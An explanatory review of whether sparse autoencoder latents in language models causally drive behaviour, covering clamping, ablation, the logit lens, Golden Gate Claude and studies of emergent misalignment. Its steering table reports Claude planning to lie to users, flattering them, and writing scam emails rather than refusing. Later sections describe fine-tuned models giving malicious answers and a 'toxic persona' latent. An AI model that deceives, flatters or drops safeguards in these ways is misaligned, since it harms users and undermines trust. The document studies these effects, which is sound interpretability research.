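# Whether residual-stream sparse autoencoder latents cause and can steer model behaviour

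## What is a latent, and what would it mean for one to drive behaviour?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger network, usually a language model, as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Each unit of the autoencoder is called a latent, or in many papers a "feature". Researchers usually label a latent by collecting the passages of text that activate it most strongly. In Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, released in 2024, for example, one latent responds to the Golden Gate Bridge and another to bugs in computer code. These labels describe when a latent is active, but not whether it affects what the model writes next. To test that, researchers have to change the latent's value during a run and compare the outputs. Most of the measurements come from small open models, chiefly the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's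 Gemma 2, for which good SAEs are freely available. Larger models may behave differently.

### From the residual stream to latents

A transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one long vector for each token position. That running vector is the residual stream. It starts out as an encoding of the token itself. Each layer then reads it, computes something and adds the result back in. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes the stream as a "shared communication channel": because every contribution is a sum, the output of one layer can influence any later layer, not just the next. After the last layer the model normalises the vector and multiplies it by a fixed matrix, the unembedding. The product contains one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits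 $\ell$ into probabilities:

$$p_t = \frac{e^{\ell_t}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j}}$$

If the other logits stay put, adding 1 to a token's logit multiplies its odds by about 2.7.

The individual coordinates of the residual stream mean little. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the Anthropic paper on Claude 3 Sonnet, start from two hypotheses about where the meaning sits instead. One is that a network represents concepts as directions in its activation space. The other, superposition, is that it fits in more concepts than it has dimensions by using directions that are almost, but not quite, at right angles. An SAE is an attempt to recover those directions. It takes an activation vector $x$ and passes it through an encoder and a decoder:

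$$z_i = \sigma(w_i \cdot x + b_i), \qquad \hat{x} = b_{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_i z_i d_i$$

Here $z_i$ is the activation of latent $i$, $w_i$ is its encoder vector and $d_i$ is its decoder direction, the vector that the latent contributes to the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. The function $\sigma$ sets small values to zero. For $\sigma$, Anthropic's SAEs use the ReLU, which zeroes negative values. Gemma Scope, the public collection of SAEs for Gemma 2, uses the JumpReLU, which zeroes values below a threshold learned for each latent. Training rewards matching $\hat{x}$ closely to $x$ and penalises using many latents at once.

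An SAE's reconstruction $\hat{x}$ of an activation $x$ is never perfect, and the difference, $e = x - \hat{x}$, is called the reconstruction error. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. On an average token, fewer than 300 latents were active, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. *Decomposing the dark matter of sparse autoencoders* recounts an earlier finding by Gao and colleagues that the error falls towards a constant floor rather than zero as latents are added. Anyone who intervenes on a latent therefore has to decide what to do with the error.

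A second complication is that each latent has two vectors. The encoder vector $w_i$ determines when the latent fires, and the decoder direction $d_i$ determines what it then adds to the residual stream. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) treats a latent as a pair of vectors, either of which may be interpretable without the other. Liu and Deng find the two closely aligned in the SAEs for Gemma 2, but the SAE learns them separately and they need not match.

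If all decoder directions were at right angles, the best encoder vector for a latent would point the same way as its decoder vector. But when directions overlap, the encoder vector has to point partly away from those of similar latents, so that it doesn't fire when only their features are present. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports the pattern this explanation predicts, though in an SAE trained on text embeddings instead of a residual stream. The more a latent's direction resembled another latent's, the less its own encoder and decoder vectors agreed. The average cosine similarity between the two was 0.57, where 1 would mean the same direction. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes an extreme mismatch, in which a latent's decoder direction is right for a concept but its encoder almost never fires because another latent becomes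 active instead.

The text that activates a latent is evidence about its encoder, but the latent affects the model through its decoder. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) build on this difference in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*. They distinguish input-side latents, which mainly detect a pattern in the text so far, from output-side latents, which mainly raise the probability of an identifiable set of next tokens.

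### Changing a latent during a run

Steering means changing activations during a run to push the output towards or away from a concept. The best-known version is clamping, which fixes a latent's activation at a chosen value whatever the input. Anthropic used it in 2024 to make Golden Gate Claude, a demonstration model that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) clamp a latent at every token position. They run the model up to the SAE's layer, encode $x$ to get the activations $z$, and compute the reconstruction error $e = x - \hat{x}(z)$. They then replace the activation of the target latent $f$ with the chosen value $\alpha$, leaving every other latent unchanged. Finally, they decode the edited activations, add $e$ back, and pass the result to the remaining layers.

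Because the error goes back in, nearly everything cancels, and the whole procedure reduces to

$$x' = x + (\alpha - z_f)\, d_f$$

Because the experimenter keeps the SAE's reconstruction error, clamping a latent moves the residual stream along a single direction, by the difference between the chosen value and the latent's original value. Without the error, the later layers would also lose whatever the SAE fails to capture, and either that loss or the clamping could have caused any change in the output.

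Templeton and colleagues express $\alpha$ in multiples of the highest activation they observed for the latent across the SAE's training data, and typically try values between −10 and 10. The encoder never produces a negative activation, but an experimenter can set one, which subtracts the direction. Interesting results usually required values outside the natural range. They suggest this is because a latent normally fires together with several related ones, so one latent acting alone has to be pushed harder. At 100 times the maximum, the model tends to break down and may repeat one token indefinitely.

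A simpler method skips the encoder and adds a fixed multiple of the decoder direction, $x' = x + \beta d_f$. This adds the same amount at every position, whereas clamping adds less where the latent is already active. Arad and colleagues use an intermediate method. They multiply the largest activation in the vector by a steering factor, add the result to the latent's current activation, and then decode. Their formula does not add the reconstruction error back, so a run with a steering factor of zero would still differ from one with the untouched model.

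Zero-ablation is the reverse operation, in which an active latent is set to zero to measure what changes. If the SAE's reconstruction error is kept, this is the same as clamping at $\alpha = 0$, and as Liu and Deng point out, it amounts to subtracting $z_f d_f$ from the residual stream once. When the latent is inactive there is nothing to subtract, so ablation can only have an effect on text where the latent fires, while steering demonstrations mostly use prompts where it does not.

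All of these edits move the residual stream along $d_f$, and the encoder affects at most how far. Successful steering is therefore good evidence about the decoder direction. The latent's label is based on the encoder's behaviour, so steering supports it only to the extent that the label also describes the decoder direction.

### The logit lens

There is a cheap way to guess what a decoder direction does without running the model at all. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced it in the 2020 post *interpreting GPT*, as a way to look at GPT-2's intermediate states: take a vector from the middle of the network, treat it as though it came from the last layer, and multiply it by the unembedding to see which tokens score highest. Arad and colleagues apply the same operation to a latent's decoder direction:

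$$\ell(d_f) = W_{\mathrm{unembed}}^{\top}\, \mathrm{LN}(d_f)$$

LN is the model's final normalisation. The tokens with the highest scores are the ones that the latent favours directly.

The lens is not guaranteed to work, because a model could rotate its whole representation at every layer, and the lens would then return noise. According to the post, it often works because each layer adds to the stream instead of replacing it, which tends to keep the same coordinates in use from one layer to the next.

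However, reading a vector "directly" treats all the layers between it and the output as if they did nothing (*U-Space*, 2026). That is tolerable near the end of the network but poor near the beginning. The original post reported that the lens produced nonsense at some very early layers, and *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) regards this failure as well established. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found a systematic bias of around 4 to 5 bits in the lens's predictions at most layers. It also found that the statistics of the hidden states drifted steadily with depth, so the final layer's matrix may decode earlier states incorrectly. The tuned lens corrects for this with a learned transformation at each layer.

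Anthropic's newer Jacobian lens, from the 2026 paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, replaces the skipped layers with their average linear effect. Its readings are still noisy in roughly the first third of the model. Its advantage over the logit lens may also depend on the model. A forum post, *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, found that the logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium.

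Arad and colleagues defend the plain version for their purpose because many latents in Gemma 2 give coherent token lists as early as layers 0 and 1. But Gemma 2 uses the same matrix to encode input tokens and to score output tokens, so a coherent list in an early layer may just show the words that the latent detects. The lens also misses some effects at any depth. Liu and Deng note that a latent can change which earlier positions the next layer attends to, and so have a precise role in the computation, without aligning with any recognisable token.

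### Correlation, sufficiency and necessity

Someone who says a latent represents sadness might mean that it is active on sad text, that turning it up makes the model write sad text, or that the model's ordinary sad writing depends on it. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

The text that activates a latent shows only what the latent correlates with. Templeton and colleagues note that a latent could in principle respond consistently to something "and then have no function". They therefore test separately whether the relevant concept is present when a latent fires and whether intervening on the latent produces related behaviour.

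Steering tests whether a latent is sufficient for a behaviour. If amplifying the latent produces the behaviour, it is sufficient at that strength and on those prompts. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns against treating such a result as the discovery of the mechanism. The experimenter has found a "control handle", but the model may normally produce the behaviour through a different mechanism. Clamping results need extra care because the values that work are often ones the latent never reaches on its own.

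To test whether a latent is necessary for a behaviour, researchers remove it on an input where the behaviour would ordinarily occur and see whether the behaviour goes away. This test and amplification can give different results. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) gives a small example with the words "Nobel Peace", in which an attention head passes information about "Nobel" to a neuron that also responds to "Peace". Corrupting the head, the neuron or the word embeddings breaks the behaviour, so all of them are necessary. But if the parts are restored one at a time in a corrupted run, only restoring the neuron brings the behaviour back.

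When several redundant components each carry enough signal to trigger a behaviour, any one of them is sufficient and no single one is necessary. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves for a simplified model that sufficiency and necessity are generally unrelated, and that neither bounds the other without further assumptions.

The same two tests apply to an SAE as a whole. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) checks sufficiency by replacing $x$ with the reconstruction $\hat{x}$, and necessity by removing the reconstruction and leaving only the error plus an average activation. An SAE can do well on these tests even if no single latent is necessary.

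### A worked example

This example shows how much sufficiency and necessity can differ for one latent. It ignores the later layers and the final normalisation, and holds all other logits fixed. The latent has an activation of 3 on the current token and a decoder direction of length 1. Each unit of activation adds 0.2 to the logit of a word that currently has a probability of 0.1%.

Clamping the latent to 30 adds 27 units of the direction, which raises the word's logit by 27 × 0.2 = 5.4. This multiplies the word's odds by $e^{5.4}$, about 221, and raises its probability to about 18%. Zero-ablation removes 3 units, which lowers the logit by 0.6. This divides the odds by about 1.8 and lowers the probability to roughly 0.055%. The table also includes a word that starts at 50%, for comparison.

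| Intervention | Change in logit | Word at 0.1% | Word at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clamp to 30 | +5.4 | about 18% | over 99% |
| Zero-ablation | −0.6 | about 0.055% | about 35% |

For the rare word, any reader would notice the effect of clamping within a few sentences, but would need to see the probabilities to notice the effect of ablation. The latent has the same effect per unit in both experiments. The results differ because clamping changes its activation by 27 units, an amount the experimenter chose, while ablation changes it by 3. The 50% column shows that a small change in logit can still matter when the model is undecided, so a latent's measured importance also depends on the text.

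The same arithmetic applies to redundant latents. If ten latents each add 0.6 to the word's logit, removing any one of them lowers the logit by 0.6, as before, but removing all ten lowers it by 6, which divides the odds by about 400. An experimenter who ablated them one at a time would conclude that none mattered much.

In real models, the effect of a push can be larger or smaller than in this picture. Later layers can amplify the push or cancel it. The final normalisation also divides by the length of the vector, so a very large push increases that length and is partly scaled down along with everything else in the stream.

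## What did Golden Gate Claude and similar demonstrations show?

Golden Gate Claude was the public part of a larger set of experiments that Anthropic published in May 2024. Until then, researchers had tried SAEs mostly on small models. Templeton and colleagues wanted to know whether SAEs would also produce readable latents in a production model, and whether changing those latents would change the model's behaviour in ways that matched their labels.

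### Clamping latents in Claude 3 Sonnet

The latents came from the three residual-stream SAEs described above. Templeton and colleagues trained them on the model's middle layer partly because they expected it to hold abstract concepts. Many latents were dead, meaning they never fired over a sample of 10 million tokens. Dead latents made up 35% of the middle-sized SAE and 65% of the largest, which left about 12 million live latents in the largest.

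The bridge latent, from the largest SAE, fires on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on pictures of it, although the SAE's training data contained only text. When Templeton and colleagues clamped it to 10 times its highest observed activation, the model identified itself as the bridge.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* examined a latent for errors in code more closely. It fires on a misspelled variable name in Python, C and Scheme, on division by zero and on invalid inputs to a function, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. With the latent clamped to 3 times its maximum, the model made up an error message for a correct Python program that adds two numbers. With the latent clamped to −5 times its maximum, the model was given a program with a real bug and printed the answer the program would have produced without it. At the same setting, the model rewrote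 the function correctly when one more Python input marker was added to the end of the prompt. The paper describes this last result as delicate because it depended on the details of the prompt.

Another latent fires on sycophantic praise. A user tells the model that they have come up with a new saying, "Stop and smell the roses". The unmodified model replies that this is an old idiom. With the latent at 5 times its maximum, the model calls it one of the greatest utterances in history and the user "an unmatched genius". Other latents had equally recognisable effects:

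| Latent | Clamped to (multiples of maximum) | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Transit infrastructure | 5 | Mentioned a bridge where it otherwise would not |
| Addition | 5 | Gave 3 as the output of a function that multiplies 1 by 2 |
| Unsafe code | 5 | Wrote a C program with a buffer overflow |
| Secrecy | 5 | Planned in its scratchpad to lie to the user |
| Internal conflict | 2 | Admitted that it could not really forget a word on request |
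| Scam emails | 10 | Wrote a scam email instead of refusing |
| Hatred and slurs | 20 | Alternated between racist abuse and condemning itself for it |
| AI assistant | −2 | Called itself "a person who is here to help you" |

### Latents in the model's ordinary answers

Clamping a latent upwards usually activates a latent that would otherwise have been inactive. Templeton and colleagues also tested whether latents contribute to the model's answers without clamping. They measured how much each active latent affected the next word in a few incomplete prompts.

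They used two measures. Zero-ablation at a single token position captures the whole effect, but it takes a separate run for every active latent at every position. Attribution estimates the same effect from a single gradient:

$$\mathrm{attribution}_i = z_i \; d_i \cdot \nabla_x\,(\ell_{\mathrm{target}} - \ell_{\mathrm{baseline}})$$

The gradient measures how the gap between two logits, one for the expected word and one for an alternative, would change if the residual stream moved slightly. Multiplying it by the latent's actual contribution, $z_i d_i$, gives the effect the latent would have on that gap if everything after the middle layer were linear.

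One prompt reads: *John says, "I want to be alone right now." John feels*. The expected word is "sad" and the alternative is "happy". By either measure, the two most important latents were one for wanting to be alone, active from the word "alone" onwards, and one for sadness, active on "John feels". The second is more interesting because nothing in the prompt mentions sadness. The model had apparently computed part of the answer by its middle layer.

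Templeton and colleagues found a similar pattern with a longer chain of inference. They prompted the model for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, with Sacramento as the expected answer and Albany as the alternative. The five latents with the largest ablation effects were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers, which are roughly the steps a person would go through. When they asked instead for the biggest rival of Bryant's team, the Bryant and Lakers latents still ranked at the top, but the California and Los Angeles latents had little effect. This is a useful check because latents that merely correlated with the topic should have mattered equally in both cases.

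A latent's activation strength was a poor guide to its importance. The Lakers latent was only the 70th most active on the Sacramento prompt, and the California latent was the 97th. Across the John and Sacramento prompts, the correlation with ablation effect was 0.12 for activation and 0.81 for attribution.

These examples come closer than the steering does to showing what latents do in normal operation, because nothing in them leaves its natural range. But Templeton and colleagues call the Bryant prompt "somewhat cherry-picked". On some other prompts, the top latents related mainly to the input words or to the output, with no interesting step in between. A latent can also rank first by ablation effect without being necessary for the answer, since the ranking doesn't show whether removing the latent would change which word the model picks.

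### The public demo

In the same week as the paper, Anthropic let anyone who visited its chat site use a version of Claude 3 Sonnet with the bridge latent turned up. It stayed online for 24 hours. Asked how to spend ten dollars, the model recommended driving across the Golden Gate Bridge and paying the toll. Asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day. The programmer Simon Willison tried it on everyday requests and reports in *Golden Gate Claude* that the first name it offered for a pet pelican was "Golden Gate", and that its recipe for chocolate-covered pretzels ended with pedestrians walking along the result.

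Anthropic stressed that it had neither prompted the model to play a part nor fine-tuned it, and called the edit "precise, surgical". The edit was precise in that it moved the residual stream along one known direction, but its effect on behaviour was less precise. The model mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge in most replies, including many where it was irrelevant, so it handled ordinary requests worse than the unedited model.

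### How strong the evidence is

The latents were labelled only from the text that activated them, so the steered output might not have matched the labels. Amplifying a latent for praise also had a very different effect from amplifying one for code errors, which would not happen if any large disturbance produced the same general kind of odd behaviour. The experiments therefore establish that amplifying some latents is enough to produce behaviour in line with their labels.

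These demonstrations don't establish how many latents can steer behaviour in this way. Templeton and colleagues picked a few dozen at most out of millions, often because they had a clear interpretation or seemed relevant to safety. They reported the cases that worked without counting the failures, so the success rate is unknown. The demonstrations also used unnaturally high steering strengths, and the later layers' response to these may be weak evidence of a latent's usual role.

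Templeton and colleagues made one small comparison with another steering method. For each of seven latents that had already steered successfully, they built a steering vector from the same one or two examples they had used to find the latent. They subtracted the average activation on examples without the concept from the average on examples with it. This vector worked about as well as the latent in two cases and failed in the other five. The comparison favours the latents, because all seven were already known to work and the other method usually has far more than two examples to work with. Templeton and colleagues say that it might do as well or better with more data, and later benchmarks compared the two methods properly.

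Critics also questioned the bridge latent's label. Templeton and colleagues had asked another model, Claude 3 Opus, to score how well about 1,000 activating texts fitted each label. Nearly all the texts with the strongest activations fitted, but weak activations are far more common. Critics pointed out that, by these scores, the typical text that activates the bridge latent has nothing to do with the bridge. For example, the latent activates weakly on other San Francisco landmarks and on other bridges and monuments.

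The Golden Gate Bridge latent also activates weakly on text about other subjects, but its largest activations have the most impact on behaviour, since a latent at a tenth of its maximum makes the decoder add a vector a tenth as long. This supports the steering result, because clamping uses the same direction at any strength, and at high strength that direction evidently represents the bridge. It is weaker support for the label as a description of what the latent usually does. Switching the latent off across ordinary text would mostly remove weak activations on other subjects, whose many small contributions may add up.

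### Finding a strength that works

In October 2024 Anthropic published *Evaluating feature steering*, a more quantitative study of the same model. It covers 29 residual-stream latents related to social bias and political views, at steering factors from −20 to 20. Between −5 and 5, the model's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, stayed close to normal for all 29 latents. Outside that range, accuracy fell sharply. If the factors are in the same units as in the May paper, the bridge latent at 10 was well outside that range. The *Appendix to Evaluating Feature Steering* gives an example of the decline. On one prompt, the unsteered model used both "he" and "she". At a factor of 5 it turned to gender in nursing, and at 12 it had drifted to the number of men in elementary teaching.

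Within the usable range, some latents did what their labels suggested. Moving a latent for anti-abortion views from −5 to 5 raised the share of anti-abortion answers by 50 percentage points. But an immigration latent changed the share of anti-immigration answers by only about 4 points, and one for awareness of gender bias increased gender bias in the model's answers. Several latents also affected topics with no obvious connection to their labels. In May, Templeton and colleagues had called their steering results "compelling evidence" that the labels matched how the model uses the latents. By October, Anthropic saw no inherent reason why the contexts that activate a latent should correspond to its effect on the output.

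In an independent attempt to repeat the demo with an open model, the steering strength was hard to set. The attempt used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has 32 layers, and a residual-stream latent in layer 15 that fires on the Eiffel Tower. The latent's highest observed activation was 4.77. With 8 units of its direction added, the model answered "Who are you?" as though it were a large metal structure, but with 11 units it produced repetitive gibberish. When the user asked for business ideas instead, 8 units had no obvious effect and 11 produced a clear mention of the tower, so the right strength depended on the prompt. Above 20 units almost all the output was gibberish, even though several of Anthropic's latents had worked at 5 to 10 times their maximum activation, which for this latent would be about 24 to 48 units.

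A systematic sweep found that the best steering strength was about twice the latent's maximum activation. At that strength, a language model judge scored 400 replies from 0 to 2 on three criteria. The averages were 1.03 for including the tower, 1.35 for following the instruction and 0.78 for fluency. An unsteered model simply told to mention the Eiffel Tower scored higher on all three. Clamping the latent instead of adding to it made replies include the tower more often without making them worse. A penalty on repeated words, combined with less random sampling, improved fluency. Steering eight Eiffel Tower latents at once, across four layers, was barely better than steering one.

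Sonnet may have tolerated a much higher multiple simply because it is a larger model and more robust, or multiples of a latent's maximum may be a poor unit for comparing models. In Llama, the residual-stream vector at layer 15 has a typical length of roughly 15. Ten times the Eiffel Tower latent's maximum would be a push about three times as long as that vector, and would swamp everything else in it. If the bridge latent's maximum is a much smaller fraction of the vector's length in Sonnet, the same multiple would be a much gentler push. The best setting in Llama was a push about half the vector's length, and OpenAI independently arrived at a similar figure for a far larger model.

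### Persona latents

OpenAI's work concerned emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues had reported earlier in 2025. Betley's team fine-tuned GPT-4o on a narrow set of bad examples, such as code with security holes, and found that the model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause using an SAE with 2.1 million latents, trained on the residual stream at GPT-4o's middle layer.

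They chose latents differently from Anthropic. They ran 44 prompts that tend to bring out misaligned answers through the model before and after fine-tuning, and ranked all the latents by how much their average activation rose. They then steered the original GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000 latents by adding its decoder direction, scaled to 0.4 times the typical length of an activation vector. For the 40 latents that produced the most misalignment, they tried strengths from 0.05 to 0.75 and kept the highest at which no more than 10% of answers were incoherent. They selected the 10 of these latents with the most control over misalignment, and only then worked out what each represented.

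The strongest of the ten, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" latent, fires on quotations from morally questionable characters and on prompts that try to get round a model's safety training by assigning it a new character. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o answer like a cartoon villain, and turning it down in the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment. Several of the other nine relate to sarcasm. The latents differed in their effects, with the toxic persona latent leading to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while one for satire did cause factual errors. Because Wang and colleagues selected latents by effect, their list also includes some whose labels gave no reason to choose them, such as one that fires broadly on fiction and narration of mixed genres.

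This is better evidence than Golden Gate Claude mentioning the bridge in a pretzel recipe, because the latent's activation also rises without steering when the behaviour appears. The rise in the toxic persona latent's activation perfectly separated misaligned from aligned models among those that Wang and colleagues compared. It was already visible when only 5% of the training examples were bad and the model still scored zero for misalignment. However, the downward steering subtracts a fixed amount of the latent's direction at every token, regardless of how active the latent was, so it can push well past zero. It therefore tests whether the direction can suppress misalignment, not whether misalignment depends on the latent.

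OpenAI's follow-up study, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, supports distinguishing between latents that can steer a behaviour and latents that cause it. It examines the latents whose activation had fallen most in misaligned models. Turning some of these back up, at 0.4 times the median length of the residual-stream vector, made misaligned models aligned again. But turning down many of the most effective ones had only a limited ability to make the original model misaligned.

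Neither OpenAI study reports what share of plausible-looking latents work, but *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) does so for four open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. All its SAEs are on the residual stream, and the Llama ones come from the same public collection as the Eiffel Tower latent. The researchers fine-tuned one version of each model on subtly harmful advice and another on sound advice from the same fields. They then picked about 30 candidate latents per model from those whose activation differed most between the two versions, choosing ones whose labels suggested a link with misalignment or safety.

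When Vetter and colleagues steered the well-behaved versions, 20% of the candidate latents induced misalignment. Steering with the strongest, a Gemma 3 27B latent that activates on attempts to unlock an "evil" mode, produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after harmful fine-tuning. The size of the shift in a latent's activation did not predict how well it steered.

They also ran the control that earlier demonstrations lacked. In the three smaller models, they steered 50 latents drawn at random from the same pool, without regard to their labels. For each latent, they recorded the highest rate of misaligned answers it reached while no more than 10% of answers were incoherent. The averages were:

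| Model | Latents chosen by label | Random latents |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.63% | 0.06% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.22% | 0.06% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3.28% | 0.20% |

Random latents almost never worked, so the labels carry information about what a latent does to the output. The averages in the first column are low because most latents did little, even though a researcher had picked them by hand for a particular behaviour. A few strong latents account for the impressive examples, and even these did not always work in reverse. In Qwen and Gemma 2, the latents that were best at inducing misalignment did not consistently remove it from models fine-tuned on harmful advice.

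## How much does removing a single latent change the output?

Removing a latent, unlike steering with it, tests its effect at its natural strength. Most latents that researchers have tested this way make a real but small contribution to the output, though its size varies a lot with the layer, the kind of word and the SAE.

### Early measurements

The first large measurements recorded how widely a removal spreads rather than how big its effect is. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, expected a genuine feature to affect only a few tokens. They took the latents active at a given token in layer 8 of GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter model, and set them to zero one at a time. They collected the resulting logit changes, at that token and the ones after it, into a vector $\delta$ and computed

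$$\left(\frac{\lVert \delta \rVert_1}{\lVert \delta \rVert_2}\right)^2$$

This measure equals $m$ if a removal shifts $m$ logits equally and leaves the rest unchanged. It was 10–14% of the logits for latents, compared with 60% for a single coordinate of the residual stream. Latents therefore have more focused effects than raw coordinates, although 10% of GPT-2's vocabulary is still about 5,000 tokens. The measure ignores the overall size of the changes, so a latent that barely affects the output can still score well.

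In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) asked how many of an SAE's latents the model needs. A standard SAE is trained to reproduce activations, which favours representing any large component of them, whether or not later layers use it. Braun and colleagues instead trained SAEs end to end, by running the reconstruction through the rest of the model and penalising changes in the next-token probabilities. In a second version, they also penalised changes in the later layers' activations, to keep the model from producing the same output through different computations.

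Three SAEs at layer 6 of GPT-2 small damaged the model's predictions by similar amounts, but the standard SAE used 69 active latents per token, while the end-to-end SAE used 28 and a second version of it used 37. This suggests that many latents in a standard SAE have little effect on the output, though it doesn't show which ones.

At layer 10, the residual stream has an enormous component along one particular direction at the first token of a text. In the standard SAE, 593 latents had decoder directions pointing partly away from this direction, compared with only 2 in the second version. Braun and colleagues replaced the component at all later positions with its value from a different text. The KL divergence, a measure of how far the output probabilities moved, was only 0.01, less than for any of the other 30 or so directions they tried. Hundreds of latents in the standard SAE therefore partly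 represented a quantity that has little effect on the model's output. But Braun and colleagues replaced the component, not the latents, and the latents may matter for other reasons.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a similar waste of capacity in several newer models. Removing the dominant direction before training the SAE, and restoring it afterwards, reduced the unexplained variance in the remaining content by 0.8% to 33.9%, depending on the model.

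*Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) compared standard and end-to-end SAEs by adding latents' decoder directions to the residual stream on text where the latents were inactive. The standard latents changed the output at least as much as the end-to-end ones. The two findings are compatible because an SAE can represent what the model needs with fewer latents without each of them having more effect per unit. The experiment tested additions rather than removals, and Lee and Heimersheim caution that comparing SAEs with equal numbers of active latents may be unfair to the end-to-end type.

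### Small groups that carry a behaviour

Another early approach was to look for small sets of latents that matter together. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, studied how Pythia-70M, a model with only 70 million parameters, makes verbs agree with their subjects. Their SAEs covered the outputs of the attention and feed-forward layers as well as the residual stream. They gave the model pairs of sentences that differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural, and used gradients to estimate how much each latent affected the choice of verb. They kept the latents with the largest estimated effects as a "circuit" $C$, and scored it by

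$$\mathrm{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m(M)$ is the full model's average preference for the correct verb, $m(C)$ is its preference when everything outside the circuit is fixed at its average value, and $m(\varnothing)$ is its preference when everything is fixed this way. A score of 1 means the circuit accounts for the whole preference.

Fewer than 100 nodes, each a latent or an SAE's reconstruction error, explained most of the behaviour, whereas explaining half of it with individual neurons took about 1,500. Removing a few nodes eliminated the model's ability to choose the right verb, even when the reconstruction errors were left in place.

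Marks and colleagues then removed latents to make a classifier rely less on gender. They had trained it to tell professors from nurses on biographies of only male professors and female nurses, so it could succeed by detecting gender. They found 67 latents that contributed to its answers, judged from their labels and effects that 55 were irrelevant to profession, and set those 55 to zero. On a balanced set of biographies, accuracy at identifying the profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%. Agreement between the classifier's answers and the person's gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to chance.

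This is strong evidence that groups of latents can drive behaviour, but Marks and colleagues selected the groups for their estimated effects. Most latents involved in a computation are not in such a group. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* repeats its circuit experiments with SAE latents and finds that between about 10,700 and 31,100 latents per example had a nonzero estimated effect. *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* (2024) reports that most latents had no causal effect in models trained on artificial grammars.

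### Latents tied to one word

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested single latents on a much larger scale in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, using about 26,600 from six models. They chose latents tied to one word because the effect of removing one is easy to predict: that word's logit should fall.

To find such latents, they compared every decoder direction with the input embedding of every token. A latent qualified if its cosine similarity with the closest token was above 0.2 and exceeded its similarity with the second-closest token by a margin in the top 1% for its layer. They then ran each model on 4,096 passages of web text. Wherever a latent was active, they set it to zero, kept the SAE's reconstruction error, and recorded the change in the logit of its closest token. They then averaged these changes for each latent.

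As a control, they removed random latents with similar typical activation from the same SAE and measured the same word's logit. After correcting for the number of tests, they found that removing the single-word latents lowered the logit significantly more than removing the controls did in 178 of 208 combinations of model, SAE and layer. The SAEs came from Gemma Scope; LlamaScope, a similar public collection for Llama 3.1 8B; and a community set of BatchTopK SAEs, which keep only the largest activations across a batch of tokens.

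| Model | SAEs | Layers with a significant effect | Median change in logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Gemma Scope | 26 of 26 | −0.0024 |
| Gemma 2 2B | BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | −0.0050 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Gemma Scope | 42 of 42 | −0.0055 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Gemma Scope | 9 of 26 | −0.0030 |
| Gemma 3 1B | BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | −0.0270 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | LlamaScope | 31 of 32 | −0.3744 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | LlamaScope | 28 of 32 | −0.0031 |

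A random latent would not be expected to affect the chosen word, so these controls are a weak comparison. Cho and colleagues therefore also tested controls in nine layers that were not tied to one word but pointed as nearly as possible towards the same word's embedding. The single-word latents still had a significantly larger effect in eight of the nine layers. In layer 1 of Llama 3.1 8B, however, removing the new controls lowered the logit by 1.32 on average, against 1.91 for the single-word latents, so much of the effect there may come from removing anything that points towards the word. The matching was also rough, because few other latents point so closely at a single word.

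The logit that Cho and colleagues measured is often not the one that matters most for the text. A latent for "Manhattan" fires mainly on the word itself, so the measurement shows how strongly the model predicts a second "Manhattan" immediately after it. This is rarely a likely continuation, so even a large drop in the logit might not change the prediction. Removing the latent could also have a larger effect on other words, even when this drop is small.

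### Reliable effects and large effects

Cho and colleagues call the single-word latents "causally necessary", meaning that removing one reliably lowers the word's logit. This is weaker than the usual sense of necessity. With enough data, even a tiny effect can be statistically significant. In layer 4 of Gemma 2 9B, the corrected p-value was about 0.00003, but the average logit drop was 0.010, which lowers the word's odds by only 1%. For Gemma 2 2B with Gemma Scope, the median drop lowers the odds by about 0.25%.

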